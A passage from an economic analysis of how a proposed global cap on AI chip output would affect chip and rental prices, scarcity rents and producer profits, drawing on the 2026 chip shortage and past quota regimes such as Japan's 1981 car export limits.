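# Scarcity rents, price spikes and black markets under a capped supply of AI chips

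## What a cap on AI chip output would be, and the economics it rests on

A cap on AI chip output would be a legal limit on how many AI chips the world's factories may make in a year. An AI chip, or accelerator, is a processor built for the large parallel calculations of training and running AI models, such as Nvidia's H100 or B300. Developing the most capable models takes thousands of these chips working together, and governments can track chips far more easily than ideas. Some people who want to slow AI down therefore focus on the hardware.

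No cap on AI chip output is in force anywhere. A cap set below what buyers wanted would raise the price of chips, let someone collect the difference between price and cost, and make evasion profitable. Economic theory gives the direction of these effects, but their size has to be estimated from markets that resemble a capped chip market only in some respects.

### The firms behind an AI chip

A few companies dominate almost every stage of AI chip production. Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, according to *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of advanced AI. Google designs its own line, the TPU, with help from Broadcom. These companies outsource the manufacturing of their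 processors, chiefly to TSMC in Taiwan, which has about 90 percent of the market for the advanced logic chips involved. In 2025 most AI chips were made with versions of a single TSMC process, which probably only two or three plants could run. TSMC in turn depends on the Dutch firm ASML, the only maker of the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits.

Most leading AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory mounted beside the processor. Its three makers are SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron. A limit on HBM would therefore also limit AI chips, even without restrictions on processor plants. The supply chain is concentrated, though Scher and colleagues note that China has an emerging one of its own.

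Many finished chips go to cloud companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and CoreWeave, which install them in data centers and rent them out. An AI chip therefore has a purchase price and a rental price, which is what a user pays for one hour on one chip. The firms at each of these stages are the obvious candidates to collect whatever a cap adds to the price.

### Two proposals to limit output

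The more explicit plan for a cap comes from volunteer researchers convened by AI Safety Camp, a research program. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button", a set of eleven mechanisms for stopping training runs above a chosen size. One of the eleven is production controls. Governments would first define a "high-performance AI chip" by its computing density, its memory bandwidth or its score on a standard benchmark. Under an international agreement, countries or blocs would then give their own manufacturers production quotas, each a right to make a stated share of the capped output. The paper's examples of these countries and blocs are the United States, the EU, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan, and do not include China.

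Chipmakers would need a license to produce above defined thresholds. They would log every batch of wafers on a tamper-proof ledger, and inspectors would check the ledger against factory output and shipping records. A firm that exceeded its quota could be fined, or lose its license or its access to lithography tools and design software. Governments could raise or lower the quotas as risks, demand and stockpiles changed. Al Ramiah and colleagues give no figure for the cap.

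They also do not discuss what a chip would cost under the quotas or who would profit, which is curious given the models they chose. One is the US Drug Enforcement Administration, which sets annual production quotas for controlled drugs based on projected legitimate use. The others are OPEC, the oil producers' organization, and the Agricultural Adjustment Act of 1933, under which the US government paid farmers to grow less. OPEC's members restrict output in large part to support the oil price, and Congress passed the farm act to raise farm incomes, so two of the three precedents were meant partly to raise prices for producers. A regulator who copied the drug quotas would try to estimate need and meet it, while one who copied OPEC would be running a cartel on the chipmakers' behalf, even if the motive were safety.

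MIRI's draft is more permissive about production. Its main restriction falls on training: the agreement would prohibit training runs above 10^24 floating-point operations (FLOP, single steps of arithmetic) and would require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. Factories could go on making AI chips, provided that a Coalition Technical Body tracked each chip from fabrication until its installation in a declared data center. Article VI of the draft, which deals with production, nevertheless contains two ways in which supply could shrink, and the authors discuss a third in their notes to the article:

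- Plants that the body cannot monitor, or does not yet monitor, must stop making AI chips until acceptable monitoring is in place.
- The Executive Council, led by the United States and China, may limit total annual production. The limit should leave room to replace aging chips and for "modest expansion for approved applications", while preventing any country from building up a stockpile it could use after quitting the agreement.
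- If monitoring production and preventing smuggling were infeasible, another approach would be a ban on all new AI chips. The authors mention this only as an alternative and did not write it into the agreement.

Only the second is a cap in the ordinary sense, and it is optional. The first could matter more at the start, since a slow rollout of inspectors would cut supply abruptly without anyone having set a limit. Scher and colleagues count the cost of the ban as the lost value of the chips in uses other than AI research and development. They concede elsewhere that the agreement "would impose costs on industry and financial markets", but they do not discuss chip prices or who would gain from higher ones in the production article or their notes to it.

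Both plans come from outside government and the AI companies. No government or AI laboratory appears to have proposed a cap on chip output by December 2026, though several have proposed or adopted measures that might be mistaken for one. For example, the US export rule of November 16, 2026 restricts Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in overseas data centers. According to The Korea Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026), it also requires companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil to apply for licenses. The rule governs who may have chips but doesn't limit how many Nvidia may make.

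*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, a summary by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, describes a bill that would permanently ban superintelligent AI, pause advanced development until a new federal agency has rules in place, and make export controls part of a push for a worldwide ban. The summary does not include a limit on chip production, and the bill is unlikely to pass, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, published an outline for legislation on November 30. The measures Common Dreams lists from the outline all apply to models and their developers. They include safety tests with a government veto and a possible 60- to 90-day wait before a powerful model may help build its successor.

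### Supply, demand and the scarcity rent

The standard analysis of a cap uses a demand curve and a supply curve. The demand curve gives the number of chips that buyers would take at each price. It slopes downward because some uses of a chip are worth a great deal to the buyer and others barely cover its cost. The supply curve gives the number that producers would offer at each price, and in a competitive market its height at any quantity is the cost of supplying one more chip. Without a cap, the market settles where the curves cross. A cap is a legal limit on output, drawn as a vertical line at the permitted quantity. It is binding if the line lies to the left of the crossing point, because it then holds output below what firms would otherwise make and sell. A cap to the right of that point has no effect.

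An example with invented numbers may help, starting from a realistic price. (Scher and colleagues put sixteen H100s at about $500,000 in 2025, or some $31,000 each.) Suppose that competing makers can supply any number of chips at a cost of $30,000, and that buyers take 10 million a year at that price. A cap then limits output to 6 million. Buyers bid against one another until only 6 million chips find takers, say at $50,000. The cost of supplying a chip is still $30,000. The remaining $20,000 is the scarcity rent, the part of the price above the cost of supplying a unit that exists because supply is limited. The yearly total is price minus cost, times quantity:

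R = (P − c) × Q = ($50,000 − $30,000) × 6 million = $120 billion

This sum is a transfer from buyers to whoever holds the right to sell the scarce chips. The diagram doesn't show who that is. It could be a chip designer, a memory maker, a cloud company, or a government that auctioned the quotas. The cap also causes a loss that benefits nobody, because buyers valued the 4 million chips that are not made at more than $30,000 each. If the demand curve is a straight line, this loss is half of $20,000 × 4 million, or $40 billion.

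Tightening the cap can reduce the total rent. On the same straight line, the rent peaks at $125 billion with a cap of 5 million chips. A cap of 2 million raises the price to $70,000 but leaves so few chips to sell that the total rent falls to $80 billion. Under a complete ban on production, such as the alternative in MIRI's notes, the rent on new chips is zero, and only people who already own chips can gain from the scarcity.

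How much the price rises depends on the price elasticity of demand, which is the percentage fall in quantity demanded for each one percent rise in price. A 10 percent cut in supply raises the price by a little over 20 percent if the elasticity is 0.5, but by about 5 percent if it is 2. Any quantitative estimate of a cap's effects depends on this elasticity, and theory does not give its value for AI chips.

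Demand may also shift, which could make the same production cap harmless or very expensive. MIRI's agreement would both allow a limit on production and outlaw the largest training runs, which would remove some of the most eager buyers. If the remaining demand, mostly for running existing models, fell below the limit, the cap would not bind and there would be no scarcity rent. If that demand later grew past the limit, the rent would appear then.

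Chip prices contain two other things that look like scarcity rent. One is the monopoly markup. Suppose that a chip in the example actually costs $10,000 to supply, and that its designer charged $30,000 before the cap because buyers had no close substitute. After the cap the price is $50,000 and the margin is $40,000, but only half of that margin comes from the cap. A company's accounts don't separate the two halves. Using $10,000 as the cost in the formula would give $240 billion, twice the effect of the cap. Competition also affects the two parts differently. A rival with a good chip can reduce the markup by selling more chips, but under a binding cap it can't add to the total supply without a quota.

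The other is the ordinary return on investment. A chip plant costs billions of dollars before it makes anything, so its owner must sell chips for well above the cost of materials, power and labor to recover the outlay and earn a normal profit. The cost *c* in the formula has to include that return. If a government taxed away the ordinary return, nobody would build the next plant, but a tax on only the scarcity rent would in principle leave output at the cap.

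### New chips and the installed stock

Both proposals limit the flow of new chips, but users compute with the installed stock, meaning all the working AI chips already in use. The stock can move quite differently from the flow. Each year it gains the new chips that arrive and loses the old ones that retire. Suppose that 20 million chips are in use and each lasts five years, so about 4 million retire each year. A cap of 6 million new chips a year, which was tight enough to raise the price by two thirds in the example above, would still let the stock grow by 2 million a year until it leveled off at 30 million. Computing power would grow faster than the stock, since newer chips do more work than the ones they replace.

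To hold the stock constant, the cap would have to equal retirements, 4 million in this case. MIRI's wording about replacement and modest expansion suggests a limit somewhat above that level. According to Scher and colleagues, an AI chip typically lasts only a few years, so a cap would start to shape the whole stock fairly soon. In the first year or two, however, most of the world's AI computing would run on chips made before the cap. Those chips would remain useful and tradable. Because buyers can often use an old chip instead of a new one, a cap on new chips raises the value of old ones too.

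### Three kinds of indirect evidence

No capped chip market exists to observe, so estimates have to draw on comparisons. The closest is the chip shortage of 2026, in which buyers wanted more AI chips than the industry could make. It involves the same product and the same kinds of buyers, but its main weakness as a comparison is that such a shortage is temporary. High prices give manufacturers a reason to build plants, and buyers who expect relief can postpone a purchase or rent for a while. A cap would forbid the new output that ends a shortage, and buyers who knew this would behave differently from the first day, probably hoarding more and searching harder for substitutes.

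US export controls offer a second comparison, because they leave some buyers unable to get the chips they want legally, and those buyers pay extra to get them anyway. But everyone else can still buy at the ordinary price, so smugglers have a legal supply to draw on. The extra that the final buyer pays therefore reflects the cost and risk of moving chips, or of renting them abroad, more than any worldwide scarcity. The Korea Times reported that restricted Nvidia chips worth billions of dollars reached data centers used by Chinese AI companies before the export rule of November 2026. Under a global cap, smugglers would have no ordinarily priced chips to buy, and the price of a diverted chip would start from a legal price that was already high.

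The third comparison is with other goods whose output or sale governments have capped, from refrigerant gases to farm products. These caps, like a cap on chips, are lasting legal limits on quantity, and some have run long enough to show who profited and how people cheated. But the comparison is limited because chips differ from these goods. A chip works for years, unlike a bushel of wheat, and its owner can rent it by the hour to someone on another continent. Chips also improve, unlike refrigerant, so under a cap that counts chips, a new chip may do several times as much as its predecessor while using the same share of the cap.

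## How far chip and rental prices would rise

A first estimate of the price under a cap needs two numbers: the share of wanted output that the cap allows, and the price elasticity of demand. Economists often assume for this purpose that the elasticity is the same at every price. Demand then follows the curve Q = A × P^(−ε), where ε is the elasticity and A stands for the size of the market. Writing the equation once for the capped market and once for the uncapped one, then dividing, gives:

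price ratio = (capped quantity / wanted quantity)^(−1/ε)

The price ratio is the price under the cap divided by the price without it. The wanted quantity is the number of chips buyers would have bought without the cap. The table shows the formula's results for a cap at half the wanted quantity, in the hypothetical market where buyers wanted 10 million chips a year at $30,000 each, for a total of $300 billion.

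| Elasticity | Price ratio | Price per chip | Total spending | Scarcity rent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 4 | $120,000 | $600 billion | $450 billion |
| 1 | 2 | $60,000 | $300 billion | $150 billion |
| 2 | 1.4 | $42,400 | $212 billion | $62 billion |

The scarcity rent varies sevenfold across elasticities that all sound reasonable.

Total spending changes by the price ratio times the quantity ratio, which equals (capped quantity / wanted quantity)^(1 − 1/ε), where ε is the elasticity of demand. If ε is below 1, the exponent is negative, so a tighter cap makes buyers as a group spend more money on fewer chips. If ε is above 1, they spend less in total, although each chip costs more. In the straight-line example, total spending happened to stay the same, since 10 million chips at $30,000 and 6 million at $50,000 both come to $300 billion.

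The formula assumes constant elasticity, which makes it less reliable for very tight caps. With an elasticity of 0.5, it implies that a cap at a tenth of the output buyers want would multiply the price by 100 and total spending by 10, but buyers would run out of money or give up on the product long before that. The assumption causes less error for a cap that removes a third or a half of output.

Even the lowest figure in the table is far above the usual estimate of what regulation would add to the price of a chip. The Astral Codex Ten blog post *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* defends Plan A, a proposed deal between the United States and China under which chip factories, large buyers and data centers would register with the government and submit to inspections. Its guess at the effect on chip prices is "I don't know, a few percent?" That seems a sensible guess for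 the cost of paperwork and inspectors, which a maker would spread over its output. An increase of 3%, for example, would add $900 to the price of a $30,000 chip.

A cap on quantity raises prices by making chips scarce, so its effect can be large even if compliance costs nothing. To keep the price increase to 3 percent, a cap could remove only about 3 percent of the output buyers want if the elasticity of demand is 1, and only 1.5 percent if it is 0.5. The post also points out that the price of a given amount of computing power on new chips falls by about 30 percent a year, which would far outweigh the cost of regulation. At that rate, falling prices would offset a 3 percent increase in about a month, but offsetting a doubling would take almost two years, and only if prices kept falling at the same pace under the cap.

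### Growing demand and the installed stock

A fixed cap that seems lenient at first can become severe as demand grows. Suppose governments freeze output at this year's level, so the cap initially has no effect, and the number of chips buyers want at the old price doubles each year. With a demand elasticity of 1, the price is twice its uncapped level after one year, four times after two and eight times after three. With an elasticity of 2, the multiples are 1.4, 2 and 2.8. In general, if the number of chips wanted at the old price grows by a factor *g* each year, the ratio of the capped price to the uncapped price grows by a factor of g^(1/ε) each year, where ε is the elasticity.

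Doubling may be realistic. *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026), a report from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that production of AI computing power was growing more than threefold a year. Part of that growth comes from better chips, however, so a cap on computing power would restrict supply more than a cap on the number of chips.

Rental prices depend on the installed stock of chips, because old chips compete with new ones. If 20 million chips are in use and a cap lets the industry add 10 million this year instead of 30 million, the flow of new chips is a third of what it would have been, but the stock is 60 percent (30 million instead of 50 million). At 60 percent, the formula gives rents 2.8 times their uncapped level if the elasticity is 0.5, 1.7 times if it is 1, and 1.3 times if it is 2. Using the flow by mistake would give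 9, 3 and 1.7 times.

The existing stock of chips cushions the effect of the cap less each year. If the cap and the yearly additions expected without it stay the same, and no chips are retired, the stock is 50 percent of its uncapped size after two years and 45 percent after three, and it approaches one third. The cushion is also smaller than a count of chips suggests if new chips are more powerful. If each new chip does the work of two old ones, the capped stock after the first year is equivalent to 40 million old chips, compared with 80 million without the cap, so it is already down to half.

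All of these ratios compare the capped market with the uncapped market in the same year, not this year's rent with last year's. Rents on a given chip model normally fall as better hardware arrives, so a cap that made rents 1.7 times what they would have been might show up in the data as a modest rise, or even as no change.

### Purchase prices and announcements

A buyer who plans to rent out a chip will pay at most what it should earn over its life, with later earnings discounted because money now is worth more than money later. For a chip that works for *T* years, the purchase price is then:

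P = (r₁ − k₁)/(1 + i) + (r₂ − k₂)/(1 + i)² + … + (r_T − k_T)/(1 + i)^T

Here *r* is the rent expected in each year, *k* is the cost of running the chip (electricity, space, repairs) and *i* is the annual discount rate. A company that uses its own chips makes the same calculation, but counts the rent it avoids paying instead of the rent it would collect.

Suppose a chip earns $8,000 a year after running costs for five years and the discount rate is 10 percent. The formula gives a value of about $30,300. Governments then announce a cap that will start in two years, and buyers expect it to double net earnings from the third year on. The first two years still contribute $13,900, but the last three now contribute $32,900, so the chip is worth about $46,800. Its price has risen by 54 percent even though the cap has not yet reduced production or changed current rents. If buyers thought the cap had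 only a 50 percent chance of taking effect, the price would still rise by 27 percent.

Manufacturers would respond to such a price jump by making as many chips as they could before the deadline. The extra output would limit the rise and leave the world with more chips when the cap took effect. How much they could add depends on their spare capacity. In 2026 they had almost none, and new plants take more than two years to build, so announcing a cap then would mostly have raised prices rather than output.

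A market for future computing would make the effect visible. In April 2026, Silicon Data (2026), a company that sells price data on computing, launched a "forward curve", which infers expected rents over 36 months from rental contracts of different lengths. According to its press release, long contracts cost about as much per hour as renting on demand, and sometimes more. Buyers who expected rents to fall would normally demand a discount for committing to a long contract. Silicon Data attributes the missing discount to buyers' wish for certainty of supply, which would also be a strong motive under a cap. Two exchange operators, ICE and CME, have announced plans for futures on the rents of graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of AI chip that Nvidia makes, according to Semafor's *The future of AI is an AI futures market*.

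### The shortage of 2026

In 2026 chip production overtook electric power as the tightest limit on new AI computing. Manufacturers could not simply make more, CNAS explains, because an advanced chip plant takes two to four years to build, sometimes longer, and TSMC and the large memory makers had invested less in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, despite the AI boom. They were wary because customers had placed duplicate orders during the pandemic to be sure of getting chips, which left the manufacturers with idle plants once the rush ended. Such cycles had already cut the number of significant memory makers from more than twenty to three.

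By late 2025 TSMC was running the production lines for its most advanced AI chips at or above planned capacity, partly by postponing maintenance. Its chief executive said that November that demand was about three times what the company could produce. TSMC reportedly turned down requests from Nvidia and Broadcom for more capacity. Long-term contracts tied up much of the rest, so some buyers couldn't get additional capacity at any price, and TSMC reserved some for steady customers such as Apple even when others would have paid more. For a year or two, higher prices could therefore do little to increase supply, as would be the case under a cap.

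Several companies track the resulting rents. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, surveys more than 100 market participants each month to estimate the price of one-year contracts (*The Great GPU Shortage*, 2026). It also publishes an hourly index that combines contract and posted prices. *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* describes the index's construction and history. iXBT's *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026), a Russian report, gives figures from Silicon Data, another data company. A third, Ornn, supplied the figures in a blog post by the venture investor Tunguz (2026), in 정's Korean report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (2026), and in an analysis by the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz that Asianet Newsable covered.

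| Chip | Measure | Earlier rent per hour | Later rent per hour | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | One-year contracts (SemiAnalysis) | $1.70, October 2025 | $2.35, March 2026 | +38% |
| H100 | Composite index (SemiAnalysis) | $2.84, October 2025 | $2.80, March 2026 | −1% |
| H100 | Silicon Data (iXBT) | just under $2, January | near $3, August | about +50% |
| H100 | Ornn (정) | $2.69, early August | $3.28, September 7 | +22% |
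| H100 | Ornn (Asianet Newsable) | January | late October | +35% |
| H200 | Ornn (Asianet Newsable) | January | late October | +160% |
| B200 | Ornn (Asianet Newsable) | January | late October | +120% |
| B200 | Ornn (Tunguz) | $2.31, early March | $4.95, late April | +114% |
| B200 | Silicon Data (iXBT) | just under $5, January | $5.50–5.80, August | +10 to 20% |

By most of these measures, H100 rents rose by between a third and a half. Before the shortage, most observers had expected rents for the H100, which dates from 2022, to fall steeply as the newer Blackwell generation, which includes the B200 and B300, came into use. Scarcity therefore raised rents further above their expected level than these percentages show. According to Observer's *Even Nvidia’s Rivals Are Buying Jensen Huang’s Rubin Chips* (2026), Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said in November that customers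 renewing multiyear rentals of Hopper chips, the generation of the H100 and H200, had agreed to pay up to twice their original rate. She also said that B300 rents had risen more than 60 percent since the chip's introduction.

CNAS states that by May 2026 the H100 cost more to rent than it had several years earlier. Contract data from SemiAnalysis only partly support this. One-year contracts cost $2.10 to $2.70 an hour in April 2026, more than in late 2024 but less than the $2.70 to $3.40 of early 2023.

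Indices of B200 rental prices differ widely. Silicon Data put the price at just under $5 an hour in January, and Ornn put it at $2.31 in early March. Measures of H100 rental prices also diverge. In mid-October 2026, an index of completed rentals from specialist cloud companies stood at $2.74 an hour, while the median advertised price was $3.53, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). The first gives more weight to high-volume rentals, and the second is a provisional median of 36 listings. Most rental volume is under contracts of six months or more at privately negotiated prices, and volume buyers probably get better terms than customers who pay advertised prices.

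A shortage can also fail to show up in posted prices. SemiAnalysis explains that providers of on-demand rentals usually hold the price fixed for long periods and let availability vary. On-demand H100s were sold out from February to April 2026, but the composite index hardly moved between January and March. A government using such an index to judge whether its cap was binding could wrongly conclude that it was not. S&P Global's new daily assessments of GPU rents respond to the same difficulty. S&P Global Energy says prices are hard to compare because chip generation, provider, service and contract differ.

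The latest implied rental prices, for November 28, are $2.95 for the H100, $6.88 for the H200, $9.52 for the B200 and $10.85 for the B300. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) reports these prices but does not name the index behind them. The $2.95 is not comparable with the $1.70 of October 2025, which is for one-year contracts, so the 74 percent difference does not measure a price rise.

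### Separating scarcity from demand and costs

Unlike under a cap, supply grew fast throughout the shortage. Nvidia's data center revenue in the quarter to October 25, 2026 was $107.6 billion, 110 percent more than a year before. Some of that increase came from higher prices, but much of it must have come from additional computing power. Rents rose because demand grew even faster. Anthropic's annualized revenue, for example, went from $9 billion to $30 billion in roughly the first four months of 2026, according to CNAS, and Tunguz found that jumps in B200 rents tended to coincide with the release of major AI models. If governments had frozen chip output in 2025 and demand had grown as it did, the shortfall would have been much greater than the actual one. But the freeze would probably have slowed demand growth too, because companies could not have served as many customers, so one can't simply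 add the missing chips to the observed shortage.

Component costs also rose, above all for memory. The increases in memory prices show how far prices can rise when a few producers cannot expand and buyers are in a hurry. CNAS reports that during 2025 some prices for DRAM, computers' standard working memory, rose more than 600 percent, and prices for NAND flash, used for storage, rose more than 300 percent. In the first quarter of 2026, SemiAnalysis estimated that contract prices for two common types of DRAM were heading for four and five times their level of a year earlier. HBM made the shortage worse, because a gigabyte of it takes three to four times as many wafers as a gigabyte of ordinary DRAM, and its makers could expand it only by making less of everything else. The research firm TrendForce expects memory to stay tight through 2027, according to The New Indian Express.

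When components become more expensive, the price of a new chip rises, but the extra money goes to the component supplier and the chip's seller earns no scarcity rent from it. Nvidia's RTX PRO 6000, a workstation GPU, listed at about $8,565 in March 2025 and at $16,000 in late 2026. Memory costs and strong demand both contributed, but their shares can't be worked out from the list price. The rental price of an H100 installed in 2023 is a cleaner measure of scarcity, because its owner bought the memory years ago. Component costs still affect it indirectly. SemiAnalysis found that server makers had raised their prices by more than their own costs had risen, and that some cloud companies delayed or abandoned projects as a result, which kept new capacity off the rental market.

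A cap on AI chips would probably push memory prices down eventually instead of up, because AI accounts for most of the demand for DRAM. Chips would become more expensive while their parts became cheaper, widening the gap between price and cost. (If the cap applied to HBM itself, HBM prices would rise instead.) The 2026 increases in hardware prices are therefore a poor guide to what a cap would do, and the rents on older chips are a somewhat better one.

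### How responsive demand for computing is

The rents of 2026 don't give a reliable estimate of elasticity. Rearranged, the formula gives elasticity as the logarithm of the ratio of wanted to available quantity, divided by the logarithm of the price ratio. If the TSMC chief executive's "three times" is taken literally as the quantity ratio, Ornn's increases from January to October imply an elasticity of about 1.1 for the H200 and about 3.7 for the H100. But his remark concerned the flow of new chips. If the installed stock was instead 60 percent of what buyers wanted, an invented figure, the same rents imply 0.5 and 1.7. Two corrections would lower all four estimates. Some of the orders were probably duplicates, so the true shortfall was smaller, and rents would have fallen without the shortage, so the true price ratio was larger. The estimates lie on both sides of 1, so they don't show whether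 a cap would raise total spending on chips, which it would do only if the elasticity were below 1.

SemiAnalysis, a market analyst, called the growing demand for AI output "relatively inelastic (for now)". It argued that AI tools return five to ten times what they cost, so rental prices could rise much further before users cut back. This is a reasonable argument that some demand would survive a large price increase, but it is weaker as an argument about elasticity, which depends on the users who are close to giving up. A user who barely breaks even will leave at the first increase, and the average return doesn't show how many such users there are. SemiAnalysis's evidence for the high returns is largely its own experience, and it also sells data on this market and helps arrange rentals.

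The price of tokens, the units in which AI companies meter use of their models, fell by nearly 60 percent between May and November 2026, according to Kress. Phillips (2026), in *AI prices are soaring and crashing at the same time*, reports that usage surged in response while spending on AI "slowed sharply", and that the businesses using AI most were slowing their spending fastest. A fall in total spending would indicate an elasticity below 1 if nothing else had changed, but spending only grew more slowly, and much else did change, including the arrival of cheap models good enough for much of the work. Mint's *Indian AI startups face margin squeeze* reports that startups' computing bills are climbing although each token costs less, which would fit an elasticity above 1 or simply a growing number of uses.

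Demand for chips also tends to be less elastic than demand for tokens, because chips are only part of the cost of serving tokens. When chips account for half the cost of an AI service, a 10 percent rise in chip prices raises the cost of the service by 5 percent. If users then cut their use by 7.5 percent, the elasticity of demand is 1.5 for the service but only 0.75 for chips, unless providers find ways to serve the same users with fewer chips. They would have limited time to do so in the first year of a cap, which is some reason to expect elasticity to be low at the start and higher later. ITHome's *英伟达披露 GPU 租赁价格上涨* reports that some buyers in China are willing to pay several times the ordinary price, but this shows only that the top of the demand curve is high, not how elastic demand is overall.

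A proper estimate would need an event that changed the supply of computing without changing demand, and a count of the chips involved. Events at the end of November 2026 came close. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, an issue of his newsletter, reports that SpaceX had cut the rent it charges for Blackwell chips from $15.50 to about $11 an hour, and suggests that the new curbs on Chinese customers might free more chips for American ones. That alone would be a change in supply. But Anthropic was returning rented chips at the same time, so demand may have weakened too, and one supplier's price cut is weak evidence of how many more hours its customers bought.

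## Whether a cap would enrich chip producers

A cartel is a group of sellers who agree to produce less so that they can charge more. One objection to capping AI chips is that the cap would create a cartel with official backing. The argument runs as follows:

1. Firms in a cartel earn more than competing firms do, because together they hold output down and the price rises.
2. A binding cap also holds output down, whatever its purpose.
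3. Chipmakers would therefore earn higher profits at their customers' expense.
4. Private cartels often collapse, because each member can profit by secretly selling more than its share. Under a cap, inspectors and fines would discourage such cheating, so the state would police the cartel for its members.

A binding cap raises the price of chips. Whether it also raises producers' profits depends on how hard they competed before the cap and how tight the cap is.

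### A worked case

Suppose buyers pay P = 100 − Q for each unit when Q units are on sale, and each unit costs 20 to make, including an ordinary return on investment. The industry's extra profit above that return is (P − 20) × Q, or (80 − Q) × Q. Competing firms expand output until the price falls to 20, at Q = 80, and earn no extra profit. A monopolist would stop at 40 units, where the price is 60 and the extra profit peaks at 1,600.

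Many industries lie between these extremes. In the Cournot model, a standard model of such industries, each firm chooses its output while taking its rivals' output as given. Three identical firms would then make 20 units each and earn a total profit of 1,200. The table shows how various caps would change total profit if producers get their quotas free.

| Cap | Price if output equals the cap | Change for competing firms | Change for three rivals | Change for a monopolist |
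|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 40 | +1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| 40 | 60 | +1,600 | +400 | 0 |
| 20 | 80 | +1,200 | 0 | −400 |
| 10 | 90 | +700 | −500 | −900 |

Perfectly competitive firms gain from any cap that reduces their output, short of a complete ban. A monopolist never gains. If it already makes only 40 units, a cap of 60 has no effect and any cap below 40 lowers its profit. In this model, *n* equal rivals lose only if the cap is below 1/*n* of their previous combined output. A cap that halved output would therefore raise profits for three firms but leave them unchanged for two.

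### How much market power chipmakers already have

Nvidia looks more like the monopolist than like the competing firms. In the quarter to October 25, 2026, it had a net income of $65.3 billion on revenue of $115.8 billion and a gross margin (the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the goods sold) of 74.8 percent, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). At that margin, a chip that sells for $30,000 has a direct cost of about $7,600. The difference also has to pay for research and other overheads, so it isn't all monopoly profit, but few manufacturers can charge four times their direct costs.

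A firm that charges its most profitable price has a margin of 1/ε, where ε is the price elasticity of demand for its own product. If Nvidia charges that price, and its gross margin is a fair measure, the elasticity it faces is about 1.3. It could not be below 1, because Nvidia could then increase its revenue and reduce its production costs by selling fewer chips. So if the elasticity for AI chips as a whole were only 0.5, Nvidia would have to be charging less than a sole seller would, perhaps because it competes with Google's TPUs or fears driving customers away. A moderate cap could then raise its profits. The rents of 2026 don't establish whether the elasticity of demand for AI chips is above or below 1.

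The shortage did little for Nvidia's profit margin, and its profit roughly doubled because its dollar sales did. Revenue grew 103 percent over the year and net income 105 percent, so Nvidia kept about 56 cents of each dollar of sales both before and after.

Company-wide margins are less informative for TSMC and the three HBM makers, because these companies also make chips for phones and ordinary computers. The memory makers' history is a better guide. They were losing money on memory in 2023 and 2024, as CNAS notes, shortly before prices jumped. Firms whose profits swing this much lack a monopolist's steady pricing power, so a moderate cap on memory would probably enrich them. A cap on finished AI chips would instead hurt them by pushing memory prices down.

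### Who along the chain would collect the rent

In the example at the start of this report, a cap created a scarcity rent of $20,000 per chip. How that rent is divided would depend first on who holds the quotas. Suppose the cap counts finished chips and Nvidia holds a quota. The memory makers would have spare capacity and would compete for Nvidia's orders, so they could not claim much of the $20,000. TSMC has no close rival, so it could refuse to make the chips unless it got a share. If Nvidia and TSMC needed each other equally, they might split the rent evenly.

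If the cap counts processor wafers at the plant and TSMC holds the quota, designers would have to bid for its wafers. If Nvidia could earn $20,000 of rent from the wafer space for one chip, and the next-best designer could earn $14,000 from the same space, TSMC could demand at least $14,000 and would bargain with Nvidia over the remaining $6,000. A cap on HBM would put the memory makers in a similar position. The plan by Al Ramiah and colleagues, with its production licenses and wafer ledger, would therefore favor TSMC over Nvidia.

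Large customers could also keep some of the rent, especially those with long contracts at fixed prices. The largest cloud companies bought $60.1 billion of Nvidia's data center products in the quarter to October, more than half the total, and some of them can use chips they design themselves instead. But Nvidia's sales to smaller cloud companies and other businesses were growing 195 percent a year, compared with 71 percent for the largest cloud companies, which probably strengthens Nvidia's bargaining position.

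Existing contracts would also matter, at least for the first few years. Nvidia's commitments to buy supplies and capacity rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, and Tom's Hardware reports that the latest increase came mainly from multiyear memory agreements. If a cap took effect and those agreements had no exit clause for a change in the law, Nvidia would owe money for memory it could not use, and would bear much of the loss that would otherwise fall on the memory makers.

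TSMC has so far charged less than the market would bear. Its main reason seems to be fear that AI demand will not last. Its chief executive said he was "very nervous" about whether the demand was real, and that careless expansion would be "a big disaster". According to CNAS, TSMC reserves capacity for Apple as a hedge against that risk. High prices would also encourage customers to finance competitors, and Elon Musk has already announced that he wants to build his own chip plants.

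When TSMC charges less than buyers would pay, the designers and cloud companies that get its wafers keep the difference. A permanent cap would weaken TSMC's reasons to hold prices down, since it would rule out careless expansion and competitors would need quotas to enter. TSMC might still favor longtime customers if it thought the cap could end, but it would probably charge more than it did in the shortage of 2026.

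### Japanese car exports after 1981

Two restrictions on Japanese exports in the 1980s show producers profiting from limits that other people wanted. In the first, Japan's trade ministry, MITI, limited car exports to the United States to 1.68 million a year from April 1981, under pressure from the Reagan administration. *A review of Japanese voluntary export restraint (VER) on automobiles* (Atsumi, 2017) reports that the limit rose to 1.85 million in 1984 and 2.3 million in 1985, and remained in some form until 1994. MITI divided the total among manufacturers, roughly by market share. The US government did not use a tariff to collect the scarcity rent, so the Japanese companies could keep it.

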